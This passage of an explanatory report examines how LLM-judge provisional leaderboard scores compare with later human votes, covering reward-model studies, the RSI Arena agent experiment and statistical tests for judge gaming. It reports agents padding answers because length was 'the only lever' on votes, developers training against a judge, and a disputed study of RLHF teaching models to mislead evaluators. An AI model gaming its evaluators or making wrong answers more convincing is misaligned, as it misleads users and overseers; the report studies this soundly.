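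Tests of confidence also need to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge is working properly if sounding sure raises the score of a correct answer and lowers the score of a wrong one. It is a warning sign if sounding sure raises the score in both cases. Voters may also reward certainty in wrong answers, so their votes are a poor standard of quality for tests of confidence.

Once the operator has found a bias, the rewritten pairs can help correct it. Leng and colleagues further trained reward models on pairs that differed only in stated confidence, teaching them to prefer high confidence in the better answers and low confidence in the worse ones. A retrained model then scored the less confident copies of bad answers higher, and its results on unmodified answers hardly changed. Compared with ordinary training, training one eight-billion-parameter model against the corrected judge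 reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

An operator who retrains a judge in this way should test other features again, because the judge may now rely more heavily on one of them. A good way to find features to test is to read the answers where the judge's scores and the human votes differ most, and look for habits that recur in the ones the judge preferred.

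## Checking judge scores against human votes after training

Most of the training experiments described so far used a second automatic judge in place of people. Only human votes can show whether people also prefer the trained models, and votes on many models are expensive to collect. Two studies collected them, but neither trained a model against a leaderboard's provisional judge, so their evidence about provisional scores is indirect.

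### Nine reward models and one base model

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on preferences), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which tests of a reward model predict the quality of the model trained with it. They tuned nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model.

The untuned model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected one. DPO then trained a copy of the model on these pairs. Everything else was the same for all nine copies, so any difference between them beyond noise came from the reward models.

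In September 2024, the nine tuned models and three unmodified Llama models spent six days on Chatbot Arena, where they were compared only with one another. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The untuned model got a rating of 1178. Five of the tuned models did better, with ratings from 1189 to 1216. The other four got ratings between 1172 and 1176, too close to the untuned model to tell apart, even though training had pushed them towards answers that their reward models scored highly. The best model's gain of 38 points fell only to 32 under style control, so length and formatting explain little of it.

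Frick and colleagues had also tested the reward models on 16,038 past battles between 20 well-known models. They measured accuracy as the share of battles in which a reward model chose the same winner as the voter. They also measured the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the 20 models and the voters' ordering. The table shows five of the nine reward models, with test results for hard prompts.

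| Reward model | Accuracy on single battles | Rank correlation over 20 models | Rating of the model it tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

A judge's accuracy on single battles best predicted the later human ratings, while rank correlation had almost no relation to them. RewardBench scores were negatively related to the ratings. In the clearest case, Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model but agreed with voters on single battles less often than any other judge tested. The model tuned with it was no better than the untuned one.

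This is probably because a judge's mistakes can average out over thousands of battles. They don't average out in the same way in DPO, because it learns from individual choices among 16 answers by the same model. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the summary on Arena's blog, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a judge for training and rank correlation to choose one for ranking models. A provisional score ranks models, so a high rank correlation, like the one Arena reported for AutoEval, is relevant evidence. But an operator can't infer much from it about what will happen once developers train against that judge or a similar one.

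A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. When the researchers scored each reward model by its lower accuracies across categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, the correlation with the human ratings peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain. An auditor should therefore ask for a judge's accuracy in each category.

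These correlations rest on only nine models, so any below about 0.67 could easily be chance. The researchers also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, so the best results were probably partly lucky. Accuracy didn't always predict how well a judge would train a model. OffsetBias-8B had one of the lowest accuracies but tuned the fourth-best model. The two Athene reward models came first and second, and several of the researchers had helped to build them, though voters didn't know which model was which. Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge could train a worse story-writer, although an automatic judge decided which was worse. Accuracy on single battles is therefore a useful guide, but it shouldn't be the only one.

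### Ten agents and two rounds of votes

Much more recently, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the training to AI agents and collected votes twice. In *RSI Arena* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), they gave ten frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same task of turning a pretrained model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into an assistant. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has about 30 billion parameters. In Stage 1, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls.

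The agents chose their own data and wrote their own training code. Their instructions said that the results would be evaluated with hidden tests and by human judges, but didn't name any benchmark. All ten agents fine-tuned on public examples of good answers, and six then trained on preference pairs, using DPO or a similar method.

Huang and colleagues then tested the ten models on 20 benchmarks and in a blind arena, held online and at a language-modelling conference in San Francisco. NVIDIA's own assistant, called NVIDIA Instruct here, was built on the same pretrained model and served as a reference. A vote counted only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. The researchers excluded battles with web search, which left 795 votes for the ratings.

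Two of the benchmarks that use an LLM judge to mark chat answers came closest to the voters' ranking. WildBench, which has 1,022 prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, and the second version of Arena-Hard had 0.85. The correlation was 0.73 for a combined measure of progress on 12 benchmarks, but only 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance.

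The figure of 0.95 is impressive, but nobody had been tuning models to score well on WildBench. It shows that an LLM judge can rank new models well when their developers don't know about the test, which is much easier than ranking them on a public leaderboard.

Length accounts for some of the agreement. The models' median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings. The longer answer won 57% of battles when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. All these correlations use ratings without style control. With style control, the correlations in the published tables are 0.88 for WildBench and about 0.70 for Arena-Hard.

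Whether any agent matched NVIDIA also depends on style control. The table shows the ratings of NVIDIA Instruct and two of the agents' models in both stages. Each stage has its own scale, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Model | Stage 1, no style control | Stage 1, style control | Stage 2, no style control | Stage 2, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1182 | 1094 | 1134 | 1054 |
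| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1161 | 1095 | 1041 | 1061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1053 | 1019 |

With style control, the Astra-trained model was level with NVIDIA Instruct in both stages, but people preferred NVIDIA's answers as written. In a short extra round after Stage 2, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained model and lost 18.

### What changed after the agents saw the votes

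In Stage 2, from 10 to 13 October, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles involving its model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve the model. A second arena produced 1,096 votes for the new ratings. No battle paired an old model with a new one, so Huang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's rating and NVIDIA Instruct's in both arenas.

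In the next table, the human gain is the change in that distance, with style control. The benchmark columns give the change in each model's score, and the last column gives its median answer length in the two arenas.

| Agent | Human gain (points) | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +9.9 | +1.3 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | −1.1 | +0.8 | 326 → 322 |
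| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −1.4 | −1.9 | 342 → 460 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +60 | +2.8 | +1.1 | 269 → 375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 358 → 382 |
| Grok 4.7 | +10 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | +9 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 523 → 414 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | −1.9 | +0.5 | 394 → 468 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 335 → 322 |

Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark scores hardly changed. The change in overall benchmark progress had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the human gain, which is indistinguishable from no relation.

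The judge-scored benchmarks did no better, although they had tracked the voters closely in Stage 1. The rank correlation with the human gain, calculated from the table, is 0.26 for both WildBench and Arena-Hard. Both correlations fall to about zero without the DeepSeek-trained model, which had given very short answers in Stage 1 and improved on every measure here. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters while its score fell on both benchmarks.

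The judges' ranking of the finished models also got worse. By Stage 2, WildBench's rank correlation with the human ratings had fallen from 0.88 to 0.79 with style control and from 0.95 to about 0.70 without it. Arena-Hard's had fallen from 0.85 to about 0.4 without style control. Part of the decline may be due to the models becoming more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Nine of the ten WildBench scores changed by less than 3 points, which left little change for a correlation to measure.

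The gains are uncertain. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first arena only on its third day, and its Stage 1 rating has a 95% interval from 990 to 1200. An error in that rating shifts all ten gains together. If the rating was 30 points too high, the median gain disappears, although the order of the gains stays the same. Models with low Stage 1 ratings tended to gain most. They had more obvious faults to fix, but some had probably been unlucky in the first votes and would have risen anyway.

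It is also unclear how much the votes contributed to the gains. Four agents trained their models on the battles as preference pairs, and four trained theirs to imitate the answers people had preferred. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers and trained its model on those. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its battles, and its model still had the third-largest gain. Every agent also had extra time and computing power, which might have produced the gains without any votes.

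### Length in the second round

One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints, although by the agent's own measurement the model agreed with votes only about as well as answer length did.

The style-control coefficient for length also rose, from 0.17 in Stage 1 to 0.39 in Stage 2, or from 29 to 68 rating points per standard deviation. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The 95% intervals for length overlap (−0.04 to 0.37 in Stage 1 and 0.24 to 0.56 in Stage 2), and the two arenas had different questions, so voters' tastes may not have changed. But an operator can't assume that the value of length is constant. A judge that had learned the Stage 1 value would have scored models with long answers too low in Stage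 2.

Even with style control, models whose answers had grown longer tended to gain more. The rank correlation between the change in median length and the human gain is 0.61, just short of the threshold for ten models and well above either judge's correlation. Voters were not necessarily rewarding padding, since a fifth of the DeepSeek-trained model's answers in Stage 1 were shorter than 150 characters, and many of those were probably incomplete. The Step-trained model gained 98 points even though the length of its answers barely changed.

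The main limitation of RSI Arena as evidence about provisional scores is that its agents trained on votes, not on a provisional judge's verdicts. It therefore shows that people can come to prefer a model without its judge scores rising. It did not test the reverse case, which matters most for Goodhart's law, where a developer raises the judge's score and people then vote on the result. Each agent also ran only once, from a single base model.

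### When judge and voters are wrong together

Both studies took votes as the standard. Votes become a poor standard if training teaches a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by comparing a model's outputs before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers, using reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS.

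Evaluators, recruited from universities and the freelancing site Upwork, typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. The key measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model couldn't look more persuasive just because it was right more often. The rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and by 18.3% on APPS, while the model became no better at the tasks.

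This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code, which they believe made the training unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a discussion of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, one commenter describes a reply that cited two papers to defend the set-up as realistic, but did not find it convincing.

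Chandna and colleagues dispute whether this experiment showed that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they do not dispute that the incentive exists. Until somebody repeats the study with corrected training, the 24.1% and 18.3% should not serve as estimates of how much ordinary post-training misleads people. The study by Hosking and colleagues remains separate evidence that a confident tone can mislead evaluators.

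If training teaches a model to make its wrong answers sound convincing, human votes won't reveal it. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and in 20% of their battles both answers are wrong. One model has learned to make its wrong answers convincing, so it wins 75% of those battles and half of the rest. It wins 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 55% overall, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If a reward model trained on similar votes gives it the same lead, the provisional score matches the human rating exactly, even though the two models are equally accurate.

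### Are votes a good measure of usefulness?

The best defence of votes is Huang and colleagues' argument that an assistant exists to serve its users, so their preference should be the final test of it. A visitor who asks their own question also knows what they wanted, which a benchmark's designer can only guess.

Some of the RSI Arena results support this view. GPQA, a science exam, required a final line in a fixed format, and the Step-trained model left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. It scored 2.3%, below the pretrained model's 14.6%, for a fault few users would care about. The Muse-trained model, by contrast, had by far the best AIME score, 66.7% against 21.7% for NVIDIA Instruct, which answered without extended reasoning. But in 8.6% of its arena answers, its reasoning used up the length limit and the site had to ask it for a final answer. Voters, who judged the answers they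 received, ranked it eighth of ten. The battle records also helped the agents find unfinished answers, repetition and needless refusals, all of which make an assistant less useful.

Votes also seem to carry some information about correctness. Frick and colleagues tested their reward models on answers that software could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Reward models that were better at picking correct answers tended to train models that voters preferred, and style control did not weaken this relation. But the link is loose. On coding problems, InternLM2-7B chose the correct answer from a pair only 44% of the time, worse than guessing, yet voters ranked the model it tuned third of nine. The reward model scored 73% on mathematics, and voters may have asked less about code than about other things.

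The strongest argument against relying on votes is that voters have no chance to see some faults. Between the two stages, the MiniMax-trained model began to help much more with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while it gained 68 points with voters. Pursuing votes can't have directly caused this, because the model did not train on its battles, and three other models became safer on the same test while their human ratings rose. But people who ask ordinary questions would not have noticed the change. Huang and colleagues call votes "partial measurements of what people value" and recommend separate tests of capability and safety.

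Much of the disagreement depends on what a person can judge within a few minutes of reading. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email can see at once whether the answer will do, so their vote is close to a direct measure of usefulness. But if they ask for a tax calculation or a piece of code, they may discover a mistake only weeks after voting for the answer that contained it. Even attentive voters can miss a wrong number in a fluent paragraph. Voters in the first RSI Arena vote passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but those checks tested whether they noticed an off-topic answer.

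## Interpreting the gap between provisional and human ratings

The gap is a model's provisional score minus its later human rating, so a positive gap means that the judge rated the model higher than voters did. Neither Frick and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured this gap for a leaderboard's first-day scores, but an operator can calculate it for every model it scores. It is the most direct test of whether a provisional score predicts the human rating, though it is easy to misread because at least seven causes can produce the same 18-point gap.

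### Measuring the gap

Ratings have no fixed zero, and a leaderboard refits all of them when votes arrive or its rules change. In January 2026, for example, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently, and in May it started adding two months of older votes to the fit, warning that scores might shift slightly. A provisional score from before such a change is not quite on the same scale as a human rating from after it.

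Measuring both ratings against the same established models corrects for shifts in the rating scale. Suppose a new model has a provisional score of 1500 on a day when ten established models average 1450. A month later its human rating is 1480, but a refit has lowered the ten models' average to 1445. The raw difference is 20 points, but the model's lead over the ten has fallen from 50 points to 35, so the corrected gap is 15.

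Both ratings also need the same style adjustment. The later rating should use only human votes, because any of the judge's soft votes left in the fit would hide part of the gap.

### Seven causes and the patterns they leave

Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap, as it did between the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which were rated without a judge. If the intervals in Arena's reply are 95% intervals, the difference between the copies had a standard error of about 17 points, roughly as large as the difference itself.

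A mis-scaled judge produces a more regular pattern of gaps. With hard votes, the judges that Kargi and Salinas tested rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. Since most newly released models from large companies are strong, such a judge would give most of them positive gaps even if their developers did not know about the judge.

The judge and the voters may also see different prompts, and a popular launch can change what people ask. When Google's image model "nano-banana" drew many people to the site in August 2025, Arena found requests for images in its vision arena, where the competing models could only write text, and added a filter to remove those requests. A judge using prompts from July would not have seen any.

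Changing tastes can also cause a gap. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains its reward model on both old and recent votes for this reason. The judge's training data ends at a fixed date, so gaps from this cause should grow as the judge ages.

Sometimes the provisional and human ratings are for different systems with the same name. A company may change a model's settings or safety filters at release, or the model may run on another company's servers. Arena had scored two versions of the image model Cosmos3 through the hosting service fal.ai, and in August 2026 it replaced those scores with scores for the model's native endpoints. It had earlier listed ByteDance's Seedream 4 separately for each host.

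The remaining two causes are selection among versions and training against the judge, both of which inflate the provisional score.

The last column of the table assumes that the operator retrains the judge on recent votes and scores the same answers again. The operator has to leave out all votes on the model being rated. Otherwise the judge would learn directly how that model's battles ended, and the gap would shrink regardless of its cause.

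| Cause | Sign of the gap | Follows one developer? | Grows with versions tested? | Grows with answer length? | Fades when the judge is retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in either sample | Either | No | No | No | No, only with more battles and votes |
| Mis-scaled judge | Opposite for strong and weak models | No | No | No | Yes, if the operator also recalibrates it |
| Different prompts or voters | Either | Only if its models share a speciality | No | Sometimes | Partly for voters, not for prompts |
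| Changing tastes | Either | Only if its models share a style | No | Often | Yes |
| Released model differs from the tested one | Positive if the tested one was tuned for the arena | Usually affects a single model | No | Only if length changed too | No |
| Selection among versions | Positive | Yes, if it tests many | Yes, slowly | Only if the judge misjudges length | Partly, since luck remains |
| Training against the judge | Positive | Yes | Not necessarily | Often | Often, until developers adapt |

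A pattern that follows one developer does not prove gaming. If the judge overrates long answers, a company whose models have always been wordy will have positive gaps without changing anything. The last row also needs a caveat, because retraining helps only if the recent votes include answers with the habits that the developer's training produced. If no other company's models have those habits, leaving out that developer's votes removes the evidence the judge would need.

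### Changes in who votes and on what

Small changes in the voting procedure can also move ratings. Arena originally collected votes for its video leaderboards on the chat platform Discord, where anyone in the community could judge clips made from another person's prompt. After the move to its own website, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. Prompt writers know what they meant, so they may penalise a beautiful clip that ignores the request more heavily than onlookers do. AutoEval's announced domains don't include video, but this difference between voters would affect a judge trained on onlookers' votes.

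Arena now inserts battles into ordinary chats and discards them if the user skips, so every vote that counts in these battles favors one answer. Suppose that in ordinary battles model A wins 42%, model B wins 28% and 30% are ties. Counting ties as half a win gives A a score of 57%, or a lead of 49 rating points. If everyone who would have declared a tie skips instead, A wins 42 of the remaining 70 battles, which gives it a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points, although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge calibrated on the older votes would then underrate strong models.

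The operator can detect such shifts using old open-weight models, because their parameters stay the same. The operator puts several back into battles and refits their ratings from the new votes alone. If two models that were 40 points apart are now 15 apart, and the change is larger than chance would explain, the voters, their prompts or the procedure must have changed. The operator should expect a similar change in the gap between provisional and human ratings for new models that resemble them.

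### Testing a single gap

Suppose a model has a provisional score of 1480 with a standard error of 4 points, and later a human rating of 1462 with a standard error of 5. The gap is 18 points. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is

√(4² + 5²) = 6.4

The gap is therefore 2.8 times its standard error. By chance alone, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 200 models. An auditor might conclude that something was wrong with this model.

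But that calculation compares the model with a perfect judge and an unchanging electorate. Ordinary models also have gaps from mild scaling errors, changes in prompts and quirks of style. To estimate how large these usually are, the operator takes past models that nobody suspects and calculates the standard deviation of their gaps. If it is 13.6 points, and sampling accounts for 6.4 of them, the rest is

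√(13.6² − 6.4²) = 12

Adding this ordinary variation to the test gives

18 / √(4² + 5² + 12²) = 18 / 13.6 = 1.3

Almost one in five ordinary models would have a gap this large in one direction or the other. Collecting more votes on the model would hardly help, because even if both standard errors fell to zero, the gap would be only 1.5 times the ordinary variation of 12 points.

The average gap for past models also matters. If provisional scores overrated those models by 5 points on average, only 13 of the 18 points need explaining. The 13.6-point figure is an estimate, and with 20 past models its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 20 points, so the test result could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7.

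An auditor who looks for the largest gap on a leaderboard needs an even higher threshold, because among 40 ordinary models with this spread, the largest positive gap would average about 29 points. Choosing that model for its gap and then testing it alone would repeat the mistake of a developer who publishes only the best of many versions.

The operator can learn more about a single gap by running the judge on the very battles in which people voted. The judge then sees the same prompts, the same opponents and the same answers as the voters. Suppose the judge's verdicts on those battles give the model a rating of 1474. The gap splits into two parts:

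1480 − 1462 = (1480 − 1474) + (1474 − 1462) = 6 + 12

The first 6 points of the gap come from differences between the two samples, such as different prompts, chance or a change to the model. The other 12 come from the judge and the human voters disagreeing about the same answers, which suggests that the judge made errors. This disagreement doesn't show whether the developer exploited those errors or happened to benefit from them.

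### Evidence from many models

Averaging a developer's gaps reduces the effect of chance. If a developer has released eight models with an average gap of 15 points, and each gap has a standard deviation of 13.6, the average has a standard error of 4.8 and looks clearly positive. This assumes the eight gaps are independent, but models from one developer tend to share training data and style. If the correlation between their gaps is 0.3, the standard error rises to 8.5 and the average is only 1.8 standard errors above zero.

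A regression can consider several causes at once. For each model, the operator records the gap and fits

gap = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × access + b₃ × c + b₄ × strength + error

Length is the model's usual answer length compared with its opponents', in standard deviations. Access is 1 if the developer could score its own versions with the judge before release, and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier selection table, c is the expected lead of the best of N versions. We use it here because inflation from selection is proportional to it. Models with few votes get less weight.

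If the judge adds 60 points for each standard deviation of length, voters add 43, and neither rating uses style control, b₁ should be about 17. In the example of selection with equal spreads of 10 points, b₃ should be about 7. A positive b₂ means developers with access have larger gaps than their models' length, strength and number of versions would predict.

Training against the judge may itself make answers longer, so a regression that adjusts for length can remove part of the effect it is meant to find. The operator should run the regression with and without length. Without length, it estimates the whole association between access and the gap, and with length, it estimates the part that length does not account for. The result can also be biased if the operator measures a model's strength by the same human rating used to calculate the gap. Votes that happen to favor the model then raise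 its measured strength and lower its gap, which creates a false negative relation between the two. The operator can avoid this by splitting the votes at random and using one half to calculate the gap and the other to measure strength.

Some of the data are hard to get. The operator knows who used its own judge, but not who trained a substitute from public votes, and it knows only about the versions tested on its site. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked Arena to add a footnote to the leading model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. With these footnotes, outsiders could estimate b₃ themselves.

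Forty models are also too few to reliably detect a small effect. If half of their developers had access, the standard error of b₂ would be at least 4.3 points, so the operator could expect to detect only an effect of about 12 points or more.

Comparing each developer with its own past removes any habit that was there all along. A company with wordy models will have a positive gap both before and after it could query the judge, so only the change counts. Other developers' gaps over the same period show how much of this change came from an ageing judge or new voters. Suppose the gaps are as follows:

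| Developers | Average gap before | Average gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained access to the judge | 3 | 14 | +11 |
| Never had access | 2 | 6 | +4 |

The estimated effect of access is 11 − 4, or 7 points. With six models in each cell of the first row and 20 in each cell of the second, its standard error is about 9 points, so the result is inconclusive. The operator would need more than six times as many models in every cell to reduce the standard error to half the estimated effect. The only realistic way to collect that many is to pool many developers over a year or more. The comparison also fails if developers seek access just when they change their training for other reasons. An operator could avoid this problem by opening access to developers in random order.

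Arena's own test of AutoEval covered more than 40 models that came out before the public label did, so the gaps between their provisional and human ratings are a natural baseline for later models. Arena would have to release those gaps, or at least their average and spread.

### Three ratings that people had already voted on

Leaderboard ratings have changed, or described the wrong model, even when no judge scores were used. The following three episodes all began before AutoEval launched on 30 July 2026, and in each the early score came from human votes.

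The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The experimental version reached second place, and Meta advertised its rating of 1417 but released a different model. In the statement quoted by Willison, Arena said it was publishing more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and would add the released version to the site. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked the released Maverick 260th of 427 text models. Most of the models above it are newer, but more than 30 were already out in early April 2025, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from the year before.

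The pattern fits the row for a released model that differs from the tested one. Selection among Meta's private versions may have contributed, but luck in the votes cannot plausibly explain a drop this large. The high rating may well have been accurate for the experimental version, which Meta had tuned to please people. Retraining a judge would not have closed the gap, because the error was attributing one model's rating to another.

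Meta explained weak arena results differently, arguing in remarks quoted by Willison (2025) that public leaderboards often reflect a narrow set of uses that differ from how people use Meta's products. That may be true, and it is a reason to be careful with arena ratings in general. It does not explain the difference between the two Mavericks, since people voted on both on the same site.

Arena now requires developers who offer a model on the site before its official release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. The same rule would be useful for AutoEval scores, because the prompts may go to a developer's servers.

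The second episode concerns OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2. On 21 April 2026, Arena (2026) announced that the model ranked first in text-to-image with a rating of 1512 and a record lead of 242 points over Google's Nano Banana 2 with web search. The model also led by 125 points in single-image editing and 90 points in multi-image editing. Two weeks later, Arena updated the score, saying the new one reflected its "full user base". The early votes had evidently come from only part of that base, which matches the row for different prompts or voters. Arena's changelog doesn't include the new score or the direction of the change.

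A second arena suggests how much such a lead can depend on the setting. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also uses blind votes, rated gpt-image-2 at 1339 and Nano Banana 2 at 1255. Gpt-image-2 should win about 80% of battles between the two based on Arena's April figures, but 62% based on those from Artificial Analysis. The comparison is loose because the sites tested different quality settings and Arena's version of the Google model could search the web. The 1375 that Arena (2026) listed for gpt-image-2 on 29 November calls for even more caution because it covers only prompts about art.

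Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the third case. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, the model launched on 9 June 2026 and was suspended three days later under US export-control requirements. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded its first Arena ratings on 11 June as 1665 for code (98 points ahead of the previous leader), 1495 for documents and 1307 for vision. On 1 July, Arena (2026) announced that the model was back and collecting votes. On 12 July, Arena restricted the model's code, vision, document and search ratings to votes cast since its return. The 12 July entry doesn't mention the text leaderboard.

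Arena gave no reason for discarding the June votes. It may have wanted the ratings to describe the current system, in case that system had changed. Doroshenko lists Fable 5 on another benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some answers under its name may come from a second model, and changing this arrangement would change the answers voters see. The voters and their questions could equally have changed in three weeks. Without the matching July scores, nobody outside Arena can tell whether the ratings changed.

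Changes in a model's human rating over time help interpret the gap between its AutoEval and human ratings. If human ratings typically shift by 8 points between a model's first weeks and later months, beyond what chance explains, then even a judge that predicted the early votes perfectly would typically differ from the later human rating by about 8 points. Arena could measure this shift using the many models that once carried its "preliminary" tag.

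### What happens to the old AutoEval scores

Outsiders can calculate gaps only if they can still see the provisional scores. Arena doesn't promise to keep an AutoEval score public once human votes have replaced it. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 showed one score per model, with no earlier AutoEval score beside it, and its changelog doesn't identify which models received AutoEval scores.

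As of late November 2026, no named model appears to have both a public AutoEval score and a later public human rating. To run any of the tests above, an outside auditor would have to save the leaderboard on release day and again after the votes had come in, for dozens of models.

### When the gap is zero

A measured gap of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, even about the judge. Given the ordinary variation in the worked case, it is compatible with more than 20 points of inflation offset by some other cause. For example, a judge whose soft votes are too cautious might underrate strong models by 15 points while training against that judge adds 15.

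Errors that the judge shares with voters never appear in the gap at all. Let Q be the rating a model would get if every vote went to the better answer. Voters add an error v, and a judge trained on their votes reproduces it and adds an error j of its own. Then

gap = (Q + v + j) − (Q + v) = j

The voters' error, v, cancels out of the gap. If Q is 1450, v is 30 and j is zero, the provisional score and the human rating are both 1480, which is 30 points too high as a measure of quality. Improving the judge with more votes reduces j but leaves v unchanged. Training that makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, as in the earlier example, can increase v while j stays at zero, so the increase doesn't show up in the gap.

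## Running a provisional score that votes can correct

Human votes can correct a provisional score only if the operator prepares in advance. An operator that starts looking into gaps between the scores and the votes a year after launch may find that it has overwritten the old scores and never asked how many versions each developer tried. Most of the preparations make the score somewhat less useful on release day, but harder to inflate or easier to check.

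### Access, secrecy and the number of versions

The operator first has to decide who may query the judge before a release, and how often. Open access gives a small laboratory the same feedback as a large one, and it spares voters from comparing weak candidates. But each reply reveals something about what the judge rewards. A developer who receives scores for two versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts has 10,000 comparisons with which to train a substitute judge. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, about 2,000 comparisons were enough for a reward model to start beating chance. If the operator returns only an overall rating, rounded to the nearest 10 points, a developer usually can't tell whether a change worth 3 points has helped. This restriction also hurts honest developers, who no longer learn which answers scored poorly.

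Prompts can't stay secret for long, since the operator often has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers. The operator can draw new prompts for every model, but this adds some noise to comparisons between new models that have answered different questions. The judge is easier to hide, which makes it harder to exploit but also prevents outsiders from checking it. As a compromise, the operator can publish each judge and its verdicts once a newer judge has replaced it, although the two will share some flaws if they were trained on largely the same votes. Regular retraining can remove flaws that developers have found. It also shifts the scores, so the operator has to rescore recent models each time and show the judge's version beside each score.

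Limiting how many versions developers can test reduces the inflation from selection. With the equal spreads of 10 points used earlier, the best of three versions is inflated by an expected 6 points, compared with 13 for the best of 20. But users get a weaker model, because the winner's real lead over the average version also falls from 13 points to 6. Alternatively, the operator can let developers test as many versions as they like with one judge, then score the released model with a second judge that no developer can query. Selection then inflates the published score only through errors that the two judges share. The operator has to maintain both judges, ideally trained on different votes.

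### Labelling the score and replacing it

Readers who know the term "AutoEval" can tell that a score doesn't yet rest on votes for that model, but they can't tell how far the score may move. An interval would give them a better idea. The operator could also give new models only a range of ranks until the votes are in. This would prevent developers from advertising a first place not based on votes, but it would be less helpful to readers who want a single recommendation.

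Votes shouldn't replace the provisional score too early, because a rating based on few votes is noisy. In evenly matched battles, its standard error is about 35 points after 100 votes and 11 after 1,000. If provisional scores for ordinary models are typically off by 13 points, the vote-based rating becomes more accurate after about 700 votes. The operator could also average the two ratings, giving more weight to the more precise one. After 1,000 votes, the average would have a typical error of about 8 points, less than either rating alone. But if a developer had gained 25 points by tuning its model to the judge, about 10 of them would remain in the average. Using only the votes would remove all 25, but the typical error would be about 11 points.

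Whichever rule the operator chooses, it should announce beforehand how many votes are needed to replace the provisional score, so that it can't delay an embarrassing replacement. Arena gives no such number for AutoEval.

After the switch, the operator can keep showing the provisional score beside the human rating, with its date and the judge's version. This takes little work and lets outsiders run the tests in the previous section. Publishing the gaps between the two scores does show developers which models the judge overrated, and so which answers might be worth imitating, but anyone who saved the leaderboard on release day would have the same information.

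### Correcting the judge with a random sample of votes

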